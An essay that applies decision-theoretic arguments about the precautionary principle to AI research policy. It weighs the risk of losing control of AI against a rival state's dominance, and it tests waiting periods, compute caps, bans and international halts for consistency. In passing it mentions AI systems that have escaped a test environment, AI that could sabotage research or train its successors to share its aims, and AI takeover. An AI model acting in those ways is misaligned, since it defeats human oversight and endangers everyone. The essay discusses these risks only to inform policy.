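Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger precaution. Under PP(δ), the weakest of his precautionary rules, people should prefer the act that is less likely to end in a fatal outcome. The rule applies only if the difference in likelihood is large enough, the fatal outcomes are equally bad, and both are more than negligibly likely. Peterson thought that no supporter of precaution could reasonably reject a rule this weak, but he proved that it is inconsistent with three other conditions taken together. The notation here is adapted from a close restatement in Stefánsson (2018), *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*.

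| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| PP(δ) | Prefer X to Y if Y is sufficiently more likely to end in an equally bad fatal outcome and neither chance is negligible | If D(x) = D(y), L(x) ≥ L(x\*) and L(y) − L(x) ≥ L(y\*) − L(x\*), then X ≻ Y |
| Archimedes | A better chance of a good outcome can exactly balance some real increase in the likelihood of a fatal one | [a, b, …, c, p] ∼ [aʲ, bᵏ, …, cˡ, pᵐ] for some j, k, l, m with L(aʲ) > L(a) and L(pᵐ) > L(p) |
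| Dominance | Don't prefer Y if X turns out at least as well in every state of the world | If D(X(s)) ≥ D(Y(s)) for every s, then not Y ≻ X |
| Total order | People can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X; if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |

In the first row, x and y are the fatal outcomes of acts X and Y. L orders outcomes by likelihood and D by desirability, and neither ordering requires exact numbers. The likelihood of x\* is not negligible, and y\* is sufficiently more likely than x\*. In the second row, p is the fatal outcome, and the superscripts give the number of ways an act can lead to each outcome. The signs ≻, ≽ and ∼ mean "better than", "at least as good as" and "equally good".

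The Archimedean condition expresses the idea that likelihood and desirability both matter, so people can trade one against the other. Boyer-Kassem illustrates it with a gamble that has a 25 percent chance each of +10, +5, −5 and −10. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the gamble's average value by 0.5, and moving 10 percentage points from −10 to −5 exactly offsets this.

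### How the conditions collide

Stefánsson reaches the contradiction by a simpler argument that doesn't use dominance. He also weakens the Archimedean condition, so that the benefit must at least offset the extra risk but need not match it exactly.

Suppose a government can choose among three speeds for automated AI research. It treats a 2-percentage-point rise in the chance of a loss of control as enough to trigger PP(δ).

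| Speed | Loss of control | Fast medical progress | Slow medical progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Medium | 6.5% | 50% | 43.5% |
| High | 8% | 80% | 12% |

Officials might judge that medium speed is at least as good as low speed, because a much better chance of fast medical progress makes up for 1.5 points of extra risk. They might say the same about going from medium to high. PP(δ) allows both judgments because each increase in risk is small enough. By transitivity, high speed is then at least as good as low speed. But high speed adds 3 points of risk over low speed, so PP(δ) requires officials to prefer low speed.

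The government could avoid this by removing the 2-point margin, so that any increase in the risk of a loss of control would count. But Stefánsson points out that even a tiny increase could then outweigh any benefit.

It could also replace the margin with a limit on total risk. Suppose the limit is 5 percent and two independent research programmes each carry a 3 percent risk. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 5.9 percent, so the government would have to reject the pair. Stefánsson shows that such a limit can violate what he calls Sub-alternative Dominance. Under that condition, someone who prefers each part of an option should also prefer the whole, provided the parts don't affect one another.

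He considers this a serious practical problem. A regulator who uses such a limit can't safely approve chemicals one at a time, but has to consider together every chemical that anyone might ever submit for approval. This seems easier to accept than a circular ranking. A household on a budget may be able to afford any one of several purchases but not all of them, and nobody calls that irrational. A government could similarly limit the total risk it will accept and count each new AI system toward that limit, though it would need some way to measure the risks.

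### Likelihoods and outcomes

Alan Randall objects that Peterson's theorem assumes people have the information whose absence calls for precaution. He is partly right, because the theorem requires people to be able to compare some outcomes by likelihood, though it doesn't require exact probabilities.

Stefánsson argues that people can often judge which act is more likely to be fatal, even under scientific uncertainty. For example, officials considering whether to reflect sunlight away from the Earth may have good evidence that doing so would make catastrophic warming less likely, without knowing by how much. He accepts that his results don't apply under complete ignorance, when no such comparison is possible. But nobody could follow PP(δ) then either, because it requires that comparison. Randall's objection therefore works better as a defence of rules such as maximin, which don't use likelihoods,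 than of PP(δ), the rule Peterson attacked.

Boyer-Kassem adds that the theorem requires a list of the possible outcomes, but many people want precaution most when they can't list them. Few people foresaw that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer, or that mad cow disease would cause a brain disease in people. Stefánsson replies that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for choosing when some outcomes are unknown. The reply is fair, but the theorem still doesn't cover unforeseen outcomes. This limitation matters less for automated AI research, because everyone already lists the two dangers that divide officials.

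Boyer-Kassem also thinks PP(δ) misrepresents precaution, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. His example is a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant. To illustrate with invented numbers, one plan might have a single scenario that kills the team, with a 10 percent chance, while the other has five such scenarios, with a 4 percent chance each. PP(δ) compares 10 with 4 and favours the second plan, although its total risk is 20 percent. Stefánsson answers that officials should merge scenarios that end in the same way, and should use PP(δ) only where there is clearly one fatal outcome. That solves the problem in the example, but officials who list the ways of losing control of AI would still have to decide which ones count as the same outcome.

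### Values that people can't compare

The Archimedean condition attracts the most criticism. Boyer-Kassem says it contradicts the idea behind precaution, that some outcomes are so bad that no ordinary benefit can make up for them. Steel makes a narrower objection. If officials can only describe the evidence as "strong" or "minimal" and the outcomes as "good" or "catastrophic", he sees no reasonable way to say which gain would exactly balance a given risk.

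Stefánsson's weaker condition answers Steel, because a gain can clearly be big enough without being exactly enough. It also allows for values that people can't always compare. Someone may be unable to rank a life with much pleasure and little freedom against one with little pleasure and much freedom, but still prefer a life with a great deal of pleasure to one with hardly any, even if the first has slightly less freedom.

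Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, examines whether the conflict disappears when likelihoods or values are hard to compare. He relaxes Peterson's assumptions in five ways:

- Some events may be impossible to compare by likelihood.
- People no longer need a ranking of acts. Stewart uses a choice function, written *C*, which only picks out the acceptable options from any set.
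- The fatal outcomes no longer have to be equally bad, as long as neither is more choiceworthy than the other.
- The Archimedean condition no longer requires an exact balance, or trade-offs in general. It requires only one pair of acts in which the riskier act is acceptable.
- Dominance and total order are no longer needed at all.

Stewart proves two theorems under these assumptions. One concerns PP(α), a cruder rule that judges acts only by their total chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose act X has a 7 percent chance of lasting foreign rule and a 3 percent chance of extinction, and act Y has the reverse. If both outcomes count as fatal, each act has a 10 percent chance of a fatal outcome, so PP(α) treats both as acceptable. But if extinction is worse, X is clearly better, and Peterson's covariance condition requires choosing it, because a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible when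 all else is equal. Stewart proves that PP(α) and covariance are inconsistent even when no other condition is assumed. He acknowledges that the conflict can easily be avoided by letting other considerations decide when the total chances are equal.

His other theorem is that PP(δ) and the weakened Archimedean condition are inconsistent. Whenever an act Y is sufficiently more likely than an act X to end in catastrophe, PP(δ) excludes Y, so *C*({X, Y}) = {X}. But under the Archimedean condition, Y is acceptable in at least one such pair, so for that pair Y belongs to *C*({X, Y}).

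So the conflict remains even under deep uncertainty and with values that can't always be compared, provided that people can still compare the likelihoods of the catastrophes in question and say which outcomes count as catastrophic. But Stewart assumes so little that his second theorem is close to a restatement of the disagreement, since a rule without exceptions is inconsistent with even one exception. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a sufficient increase in the risk of catastrophe will reject the exception, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. However, they can't consistently claim that their rule also allows trade-offs in such cases.

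When values are hard to compare, a compromise may also be harder to defend. Stewart describes a common approach to such values, in which an option is acceptable if at least one reasonable ranking puts it first. Suppose officials who fear a loss of control rank restriction first, slowing down without giving up the lead second, and full speed last, while officials who fear the rival rank them in the opposite order. Restriction and full speed are acceptable, but slowing down is not, because neither group puts it first. A government that wants to defend slowing down needs a reasonable ranking that puts that option first.

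### Precaution as a rule about belief

Peterson concluded that precaution should not guide actions, but he didn't abandon it. In *Should the precautionary principle guide our actions or our beliefs?* (2007), he distinguishes a rule about what doctors and other decision-makers should do from a rule about what they should believe, and his theorem applies only to the rule about action.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peterson addresses his rule about belief to decision-makers, not scientists. Under this rule, they should give priority to acquiring beliefs that are likely to protect human health over beliefs that are likely to be true. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* (2021) lists principles behind this view, including a preference for false alarms over missed dangers and an "ecumenical principle" that decision-makers should consider the views of all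 experts. *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment* (2025) extends the discussion to the beliefs of lawmaking institutions.

John Harris and Søren Holm object that anyone who discounts evidence in one direction will form a distorted picture of the world. Limiting the precautionary rule to officials reduces this danger, since scientists can still aim for the truth. This limit doesn't help much with automated AI research, though, because a government that believed both the warnings about losing control of AI and the warnings about a rival would still not know which danger was larger.

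Even a rule about belief needs a standard of evidence. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, argue that a fixed standard can't explain why a possible catastrophe deserves special treatment. But if the standard falls as the harm grows, somebody has to judge how bad the harm is. An environmental agency considers the extinction of a species of Alaskan salmon a disaster that justifies action on weak evidence, while a company that wants to build there considers it a minor loss. If anyone's alarm is enough to lower the standard, the standard will be low in almost every case, because nearly every outcome is terrible for someone. If officials average everyone's interests, the standard may barely change with the size of the actual harm.

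This problem is milder for a loss of control than for salmon, because a loss of control would harm nearly everyone. It is worse for the risk from rival states, because one country's permanent defeat may benefit another's government. A standard of proof based on one state's interests would favour evidence about that state's enemies, so each rival would need less proof to justify racing than the other side would accept.

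Carter and Peterson raise a further difficulty about ignoring tiny risks. Multiplying a risk by officials' confidence in the estimate can make an unreliable estimate look reassuring, but setting separate limits for risk and confidence also causes trouble. Suppose officials ignore a risk if it is below one in a million and they are at least 90 percent confident in the estimate. They would ignore a risk of 0.9 in a million with 91 percent confidence, but not a risk of one in a billion with 89 percent confidence. The difficulty is real, but it arises near the cut-off in any regulation that has one, and it counts against rigid limits more than against cautious belief.

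### Absolute priority in the three-option case

PP(δ) covers acts with one fatal outcome each, whereas each of the state's three options could end in either a loss of control or lasting foreign domination. A government could extend the rule by giving absolute priority to avoiding a loss of control and considering the risk of foreign domination only to break ties. Decision theorists call such an ordering lexical, because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) developed a model of this kind with several levels of catastrophe. Ordinary expected utility theory is a special case of their model, so absolute priority can be consistent.

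What it costs is easiest to see with assumed numbers.

| Option | Chance of a loss of control | Chance of lasting foreign domination |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 4.6% | 5% |
| Slow within the lead | 4% | 10% |
| Restrict alone | 3.4% | 40% |

Absolute priority favours restriction, and would do so even if restriction lowered the chance of a loss of control only from 4 percent to 3.9999 percent. The government would then accept a chance of foreign domination 30 percentage points higher than under slowing down, in order to reduce the chance of losing control by one in a million. In ordinary weighing, that makes sense only if a loss of control is more than 300,000 times as bad as foreign domination. If a careless rival raised the chance of a loss of control under restriction to 4.0001 percent, the rule would favour slowing down. Nobody can estimate these chances to four decimal places, so an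 error in the forecast could determine the policy.

An official might therefore ignore any difference in the chance of losing control that is smaller than 1 percentage point, and compare the rival-state risks instead. In the table, that chance differs by only 0.6 points between full speed and slowing down, and by the same amount between slowing down and restriction, so full speed beats slowing down and slowing down beats restriction. But full speed and restriction differ by 1.2 points, which is too large to ignore, so restriction beats full speed. Every option loses to another, which is the same kind of cycle that Stefánsson found in PP(δ).

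If the government gives up absolute priority, it has to weigh the two dangers. Suppose a loss of control is *w* times as bad as lasting foreign domination. If these are the only harms that count, full speed is best when *w* is below about 8, slowing down is best when it is between about 8 and 50, and restriction is best when it is above 50. The government can be very cautious about losing control by choosing a high value of *w*, and its ranking will never be circular. But it has to defend that value, and it needs at least rough probabilities.

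Stewart suggests a way to combine weighing with precaution when the probabilities are known only as ranges. The government first keeps every option that has the highest expected score under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Among those, it chooses the option whose lowest expected score is highest.

The scores assumed for the maximin example show how this works. Suppose the rival has a 50 percent chance of racing, and the chance that fast automation is hazardous lies somewhere between 10 and 60 percent. As the chance of hazard rises, the expected score falls from 90 to 40 for full speed, from 84.5 to 57 for slowing down, and from 48.5 to 41 for restriction. Restriction never has the highest expected score, so it is eliminated. Slowing down is then chosen over full speed because its lowest expected score is 57, compared with 40 for full speed.

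The order of the two steps matters. Paul Bartha and his co-authors put avoiding catastrophe first and expected utility second, which brings back absolute priority. Stewart's reverse order should appeal more to people who accept trade-offs, because caution can then never select an option that is worse than another under every reasonable estimate. The result still depends heavily on the facts. If slowing down gets the lower scores, which assume the rival might overtake unnoticed, it is never the best option and drops out, and restriction beats full speed by 41 to 40.

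## Testing whether a restriction defeats its own purpose

A government that lacks even rough probabilities for the two dangers can ask the simpler question of whether each restriction could cause the kind of catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Steel built a method around this question. By the end of 2026, there were several concrete proposals to test with it, from a two-week wait at one company to a worldwide halt.

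### Steel's four steps

Steel thinks a precaution should be as aggressive as the threat is plausible and severe. Other defenders of precaution had already asked for this, under the name of proportionality, but he found their wording too vague to show that precaution doesn't contradict itself. He therefore divides proportionality into a consistency test and an efficiency test. Combined with his advice on choosing a version of the principle, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, they give a procedure with four steps:

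1. Choose a safety target, and define the harm as a failure to meet it.
2. Choose the least demanding knowledge condition that yields a consistent principle.
3. Reject any precaution that the same principle also recommends against.
4. Among the precautions that remain, take the least costly.

In the second step, a low standard of evidence protects people from more threats, but it also makes more of a precaution's possible side effects count against it. So officials start with a low standard and raise it only until the principle no longer rules out the precaution it recommends. They may not raise it so far that they have to wait for the science to be settled, because Steel's rule against paralysis by uncertainty still applies.

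Steel's example of pre-emptive war shows how the third step works. Suppose officials want to invade a country because it might have weapons that could kill hundreds of thousands of people. If the war might kill as many, and the evidence for that is just as good, the principle that supports the invasion also counts against it. Steel concludes that if no version of the principle can consistently recommend a war, nobody can use the principle to justify it.

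### A target that covers both dangers

For AI, the safety target could be that no large population permanently loses the power to correct or remove whoever, or whatever, governs it. A loss of control to AI systems would miss this target, and so would lasting domination by a rival state. With a single target, officials can't list only the catastrophe they fear. A government's own permanent domination of its rival would also count as a harm, which that government might dislike.

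The weakest possible knowledge condition requires only that nothing rules the harm out. It fails because, as Manson argued, any precaution could conceivably end in disaster. The next step up is close to a version of the principle that Boyer describes as one of Steel's favourites. That version applies when there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" leading from an activity to a catastrophe. Here, a path counts as plausible if people can describe how it would happen and have some evidence for each main step. Both dangers meet that standard, and it doesn't rule out every restriction, so officials don't need to require stronger evidence.

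A restriction fails the test if it creates a plausible new way for the harm to happen or clearly makes an existing one more likely. It can pass even if some danger remains, as seat belts do even though people still die wearing them. The unqualified strong version of the precautionary principle lacked this distinction, so it forbade even a careful slowdown.

### A ban by one country

A ban on automated AI research that lasted several years in one country would fail this test. Most estimates put the American lead over China at four to nine months, so a rival that kept working would probably be ahead long before the ban ended. Whether the rival would stay ahead is much more speculative, but fast automation could make its lead last, and the standard requires only a plausible path. A ban of two or three months would pass, because the American lead would probably outlast it.

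Some people reject this reasoning. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. He is writing about companies, but a state could adopt the same rule. A state that did so would be judging its own conduct rather than the outcome. Steel's test would then no longer apply, because the safety target doesn't depend on which country causes the disaster.

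A supporter of SURA can also accept the test and argue that one developer's decision to stop might alarm the others enough to make them stop too, so no rival would pull ahead. That could happen, but officials would need much more than hope before they could dismiss the scenario in which a rival keeps racing.

### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposal is milder. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent only what he calls full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved. Companies could still use AI to filter data or speed up calculations on their chips, as they have for years.

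Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making AI more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

The AI Futures Project, Westover's forecasting group, has modelled both. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates for the full automation of AI research and for the point at which AI can do nearly all white-collar work.

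| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the shorter wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. All four estimates are midpoints of wide ranges.

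Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Their results agree well with Lifland's but are not independent evidence, because any mistake in the model would affect both.

The delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a company can do research at 3 times human speed with the new model and 2.5 times with the old one. In a 60-day wait, it does 150 days' worth of human-speed research instead of 180. With the new model, it can do the missing 30 days' worth in 10 days. So each 60-day wait delays the research by 10 days, and twelve waits in a row, over about two years, delay it by four months.

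In his own, simpler calculation, Häggström supposes that people would lose control after six more generations of Claude and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, for a total delay of 84 days. He finds even that pitiful, and the real delay would probably be shorter because progress wouldn't stop.

The 14-day wait easily passes the consistency test. The longer wait probably passes too, since it would use up about two months of the lead by the time AI research was fully automated. But if the lead is only four months, a delay of up to five months to the later milestone could use up all of it. The agency should therefore be able to shorten the wait as well as lengthen it.

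### A cap on computing power

A government could also limit the computing power used for the research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes that a company may use only a fixed share of its computing power to make AI more capable. The paper's example company uses 64 percent. A 15 percent cap would cut that by more than three-quarters and free the difference for serving customers and for safety research.

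To enforce the cap, someone has to know what the chips are doing. Larsen and Dean want each company to log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals after an independent auditor has checked them. They admit that the sorting will be hard, since many experiments serve both safety and capability. They would count these experiments towards the cap.

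They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI ever faster, by a year. If only American companies had to obey the cap and China kept its pace, the estimated American lead of four to nine months would become a deficit of three to eight months. The cap therefore fails the consistency test if one country maintains it alone for its full length.

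The cap has an advantage over a ban, though, because it reduces the lead gradually and officials can loosen it at any time. A government would pass the test if it tracked the rival and raised the cap when the lead shrank to, say, two months. The cap also limits the share of computing power used for capability research rather than the amount, so if the example company's total computing power doubled every year, its capability research would return to its original amount in a little over two years.

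### An international halt

If both countries stopped, neither would pull ahead, so an international halt on automated AI research passes the test in principle. In practice, the result depends on whether compliance can be verified.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, describes how such a halt could go wrong. It considers an arrangement in which countries that catch a cheater respond by quickly destroying its computing power. If they took several days to notice, the cheater's intelligence explosion might already be over. Or the cheater might copy its model weights and research findings out of the data centres before the attack, and have a decisive head start when everybody rebuilt. Millions of expert-level AI systems could also help it look for weaknesses in the verification scheme. Forethought proposes that AI systems worldwide have safeguards against giving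 such help.

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is evidence that states cheat on agreements that can't be verified, so a halt that relied on trust alone would fail the test. A halt would pass if inspectors could catch a cheater before it benefited from cheating. Starting the halt early would help because a cheater would have more progress to make in secret, although any chips built during the halt would speed up that progress.

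Enforcement might create a danger of its own. Whoever controlled the world's computing power might never give up that control, which would miss the safety target just as a rival's victory would. An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data centres might start a war, which the target as worded here doesn't cover. Officials would need to widen the target to include war before approving such attacks, and the attacks would then face the same problem as Steel's pre-emptive war.

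### Pause, negotiate and resume if talks fail

Lifland and his colleagues recommend that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, it would proceed as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. Amodei opposes this kind of pause.

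The option to resume is meant to keep a rival from winning, and it mostly does. But the rival could keep the talks going without intending to agree. If the lead is six months and the talks take five, the state resumes with one month of its lead left and has to hurry. A deadline fixed in advance would prevent this, but the rival would then know how long it needs to stall.

A pause with a deadline passes the consistency test. The research that follows a failed negotiation does not, at least as a precaution, because it is meant to keep a rival from winning and could plausibly lead to a loss of control. The plan can still be the best one available, but in its last stage the precautionary principle supports only the government's effort to go slowly, not the research itself.

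| Measure | When it could lead to the other catastrophe | Result of the consistency test |
|---|---|---|
| Ban by one country for several years | A rival keeps working and overtakes | Fails |
| 14-day wait | No plausible path | Passes |
| 60 to 90 day wait | The lead is very short | Passes if officials can shorten it |
| 15 percent cap in one country | The cap outlasts the lead | Passes only if officials loosen it in time |
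| International halt | Inspectors miss a cheater, or enforcers keep permanent control | Passes only with fast, reliable verification |
| Pause, then talks | The talks outlast the lead | Passes with a deadline; resuming does not |

### Whether the measures that pass are too weak

Steel's last step is to take the least costly measure that remains. Of those in the table, that is almost certainly the 14-day wait, which also does the least. He can't have intended this, so a sensible reading is that officials should compare costs only among measures that give enough protection. But they can't learn from the consistency test how much protection is enough.

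The main objection to the whole method is that the less a restriction in one country delays research, the more easily it passes the test but the less it protects people. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. If he is right, no restriction by one country can both pass the test and reduce the risk that much. Amodei is more optimistic and hopes for an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock point out that his own waiting period wouldn't provide that much time. Larsen and Dean consider even their one-year delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over.

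The size of the delays depends on how much AI will speed up research, which is contested. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters expected full automation of AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They had just revised their views because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had probably caused about four-fifths of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Epoch AI's index and Google's safety report had given less reason to expect such an acceleration. If AI contributes less than the forecasters think, waiting periods will delay progress less, because researchers will lose less by going without the newest model. There would also be less acceleration to fear, so a weak measure might be enough.

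If the forecast is roughly correct, the objection is serious. Supporters of these measures have two main replies.

### Combining measures

One reply is to use several restrictions together. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends layered limits on computing power for AI research, plus a tax on deploying models above a certain level of capability. It argues that a simple pause is badly timed because it doesn't give people the most time in the critical stages, when AI systems have become dangerous. By the same reasoning, two extra months near full automation may be more useful than two extra months today.

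The waiting period could also be stricter. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies do AI research only with models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. This would slow progress and also delay the point at which AI systems could sabotage the research or train their successors to share their aims.

But a combination of restrictions has to pass the consistency test as a whole. If the lead is four months, a two-month delay and a three-month delay might each be safe, while together they could use up the lead.

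A restriction is less likely to defeat its own purpose if it is paired with measures that slow the rival. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports and accepts Amodei's answer to worries about China, which is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backs three bills meant to restrain China. If tighter chip controls and better protection against theft added six months to the lead, a restriction could last about six months longer without defeating its purpose. This is the better form of the answer, but it could make an agreement harder, since China is unlikely to see measures against its own industry as friendly.

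### Using the time to reach an agreement

The other reply is that a short delay is worthwhile if it leads to something lasting. Larsen and Dean want governments to spend the year working on a more durable arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a loss of control is 10 percent and that a year's delay alone lowers it to 9.5 percent. If the delay also brings a one-in-four chance of an agreement that would lower the risk to 2 percent, the overall risk falls to 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 9.5, or about 7.6 percent, and most of the reduction comes from the possible agreement.

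Some weak measures also make an agreement easier to reach. Audited reports on computing power would show competitors that a company was slowing down, and governments could later use the same records to check on one another. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day trial partly as practice. He is less impressed by its decision to delay a large training run by six weeks while other research continues. In his group's model, that delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect.

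The strength of this reply depends on the prospects for talks, and expectations for those were low in September 2026. A government that chose a weak measure because it would lead to an agreement, but then didn't seriously pursue one, would gain little from the delay.

### Adjusting the evidence to suit the conclusion

The philosopher Christian Munthe makes a more basic objection to Steel's method in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification* (2015). He argues that its consistency and efficiency tests apply to precautions, not to the versions of the principle behind them. People can set the harm and knowledge conditions in "innumerable ways", and each resulting version may consistently recommend something different. In his view, even a version that blocked every precaution would be useless in practice rather than refuted.

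Two officials could each apply a consistent principle and reach opposite conclusions about automating AI research, depending on the evidence they require before counting a risk. An official who wants a long ban could require evidence from experiments. AI systems have escaped from a test environment, but nobody can run an experiment on world domination, so only the risk of losing control of AI would count, and the ban would pass the test. A colleague who wants to race could require historical precedent. States have conquered other states, but no AI system has ever governed people, so only the risk from a rival would count, and racing would pass.

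Steel's second step rules out much of this manipulation, because it requires officials to use the least demanding condition that works. Under a plausible-path standard both dangers count, and neither official may choose a stricter standard just to exclude the inconvenient one. But this assumes that people can rank standards of evidence from lenient to strict. Experiments and historical precedents are different kinds of evidence, and neither is clearly the stricter requirement.

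The answer also depends on which measures officials consider. If they consider waiting periods and caps, a low standard of evidence is enough. If they consider only a long ban, Steel's procedure requires them to keep raising the standard until the precautionary principle no longer counts against the ban it recommends. That is reasonable when the evidence for one danger is stronger, as it was with phthalates in toys. For AI, it reopens the dispute over whether the evidence is stronger for a loss of control or for a rival's victory.

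Boyer is more sympathetic to Steel than Munthe is, and mentions that Steel proves a theorem about the uniqueness of suitable versions. He also concludes that nobody can apply the proposal without value judgments. Munthe thinks those judgments need an ethical theory of risk, which Steel deliberately avoids, and that the two approaches would work well together. A more modest safeguard is to fix the target and the standard of evidence before considering any particular restriction. Officials would find it harder to tailor the standard before they know what it would permit.

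### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

Because so much depends on judgment, it matters who decides. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios article, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for instance by keeping out competitors.

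Sacks had already objected in September that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Häggström, who fears extinction, agrees on that point. Anthropic's 14-day trial shows that they are partly right. But a company that waited alone would lose some ground to its competitors with each new model, and a rule that binds everyone removes that problem. So companies that could slow down alone may still be sincere in asking for a law.

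Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) makes a more careful version of the complaint. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, and he wants regulation, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down.

The charge fits some parts of Amodei's plan better than others. Mandatory audits and risk assessments cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly burden whichever company was ahead, so it would be a poor way to hold back competitors. The agency that could lengthen the wait is a more likely target for capture, because a company with influence there could seek a longer wait for a competitor's model than for its own. Congress could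 reduce that risk by setting the criteria in law and requiring the agency to publish its reasons.
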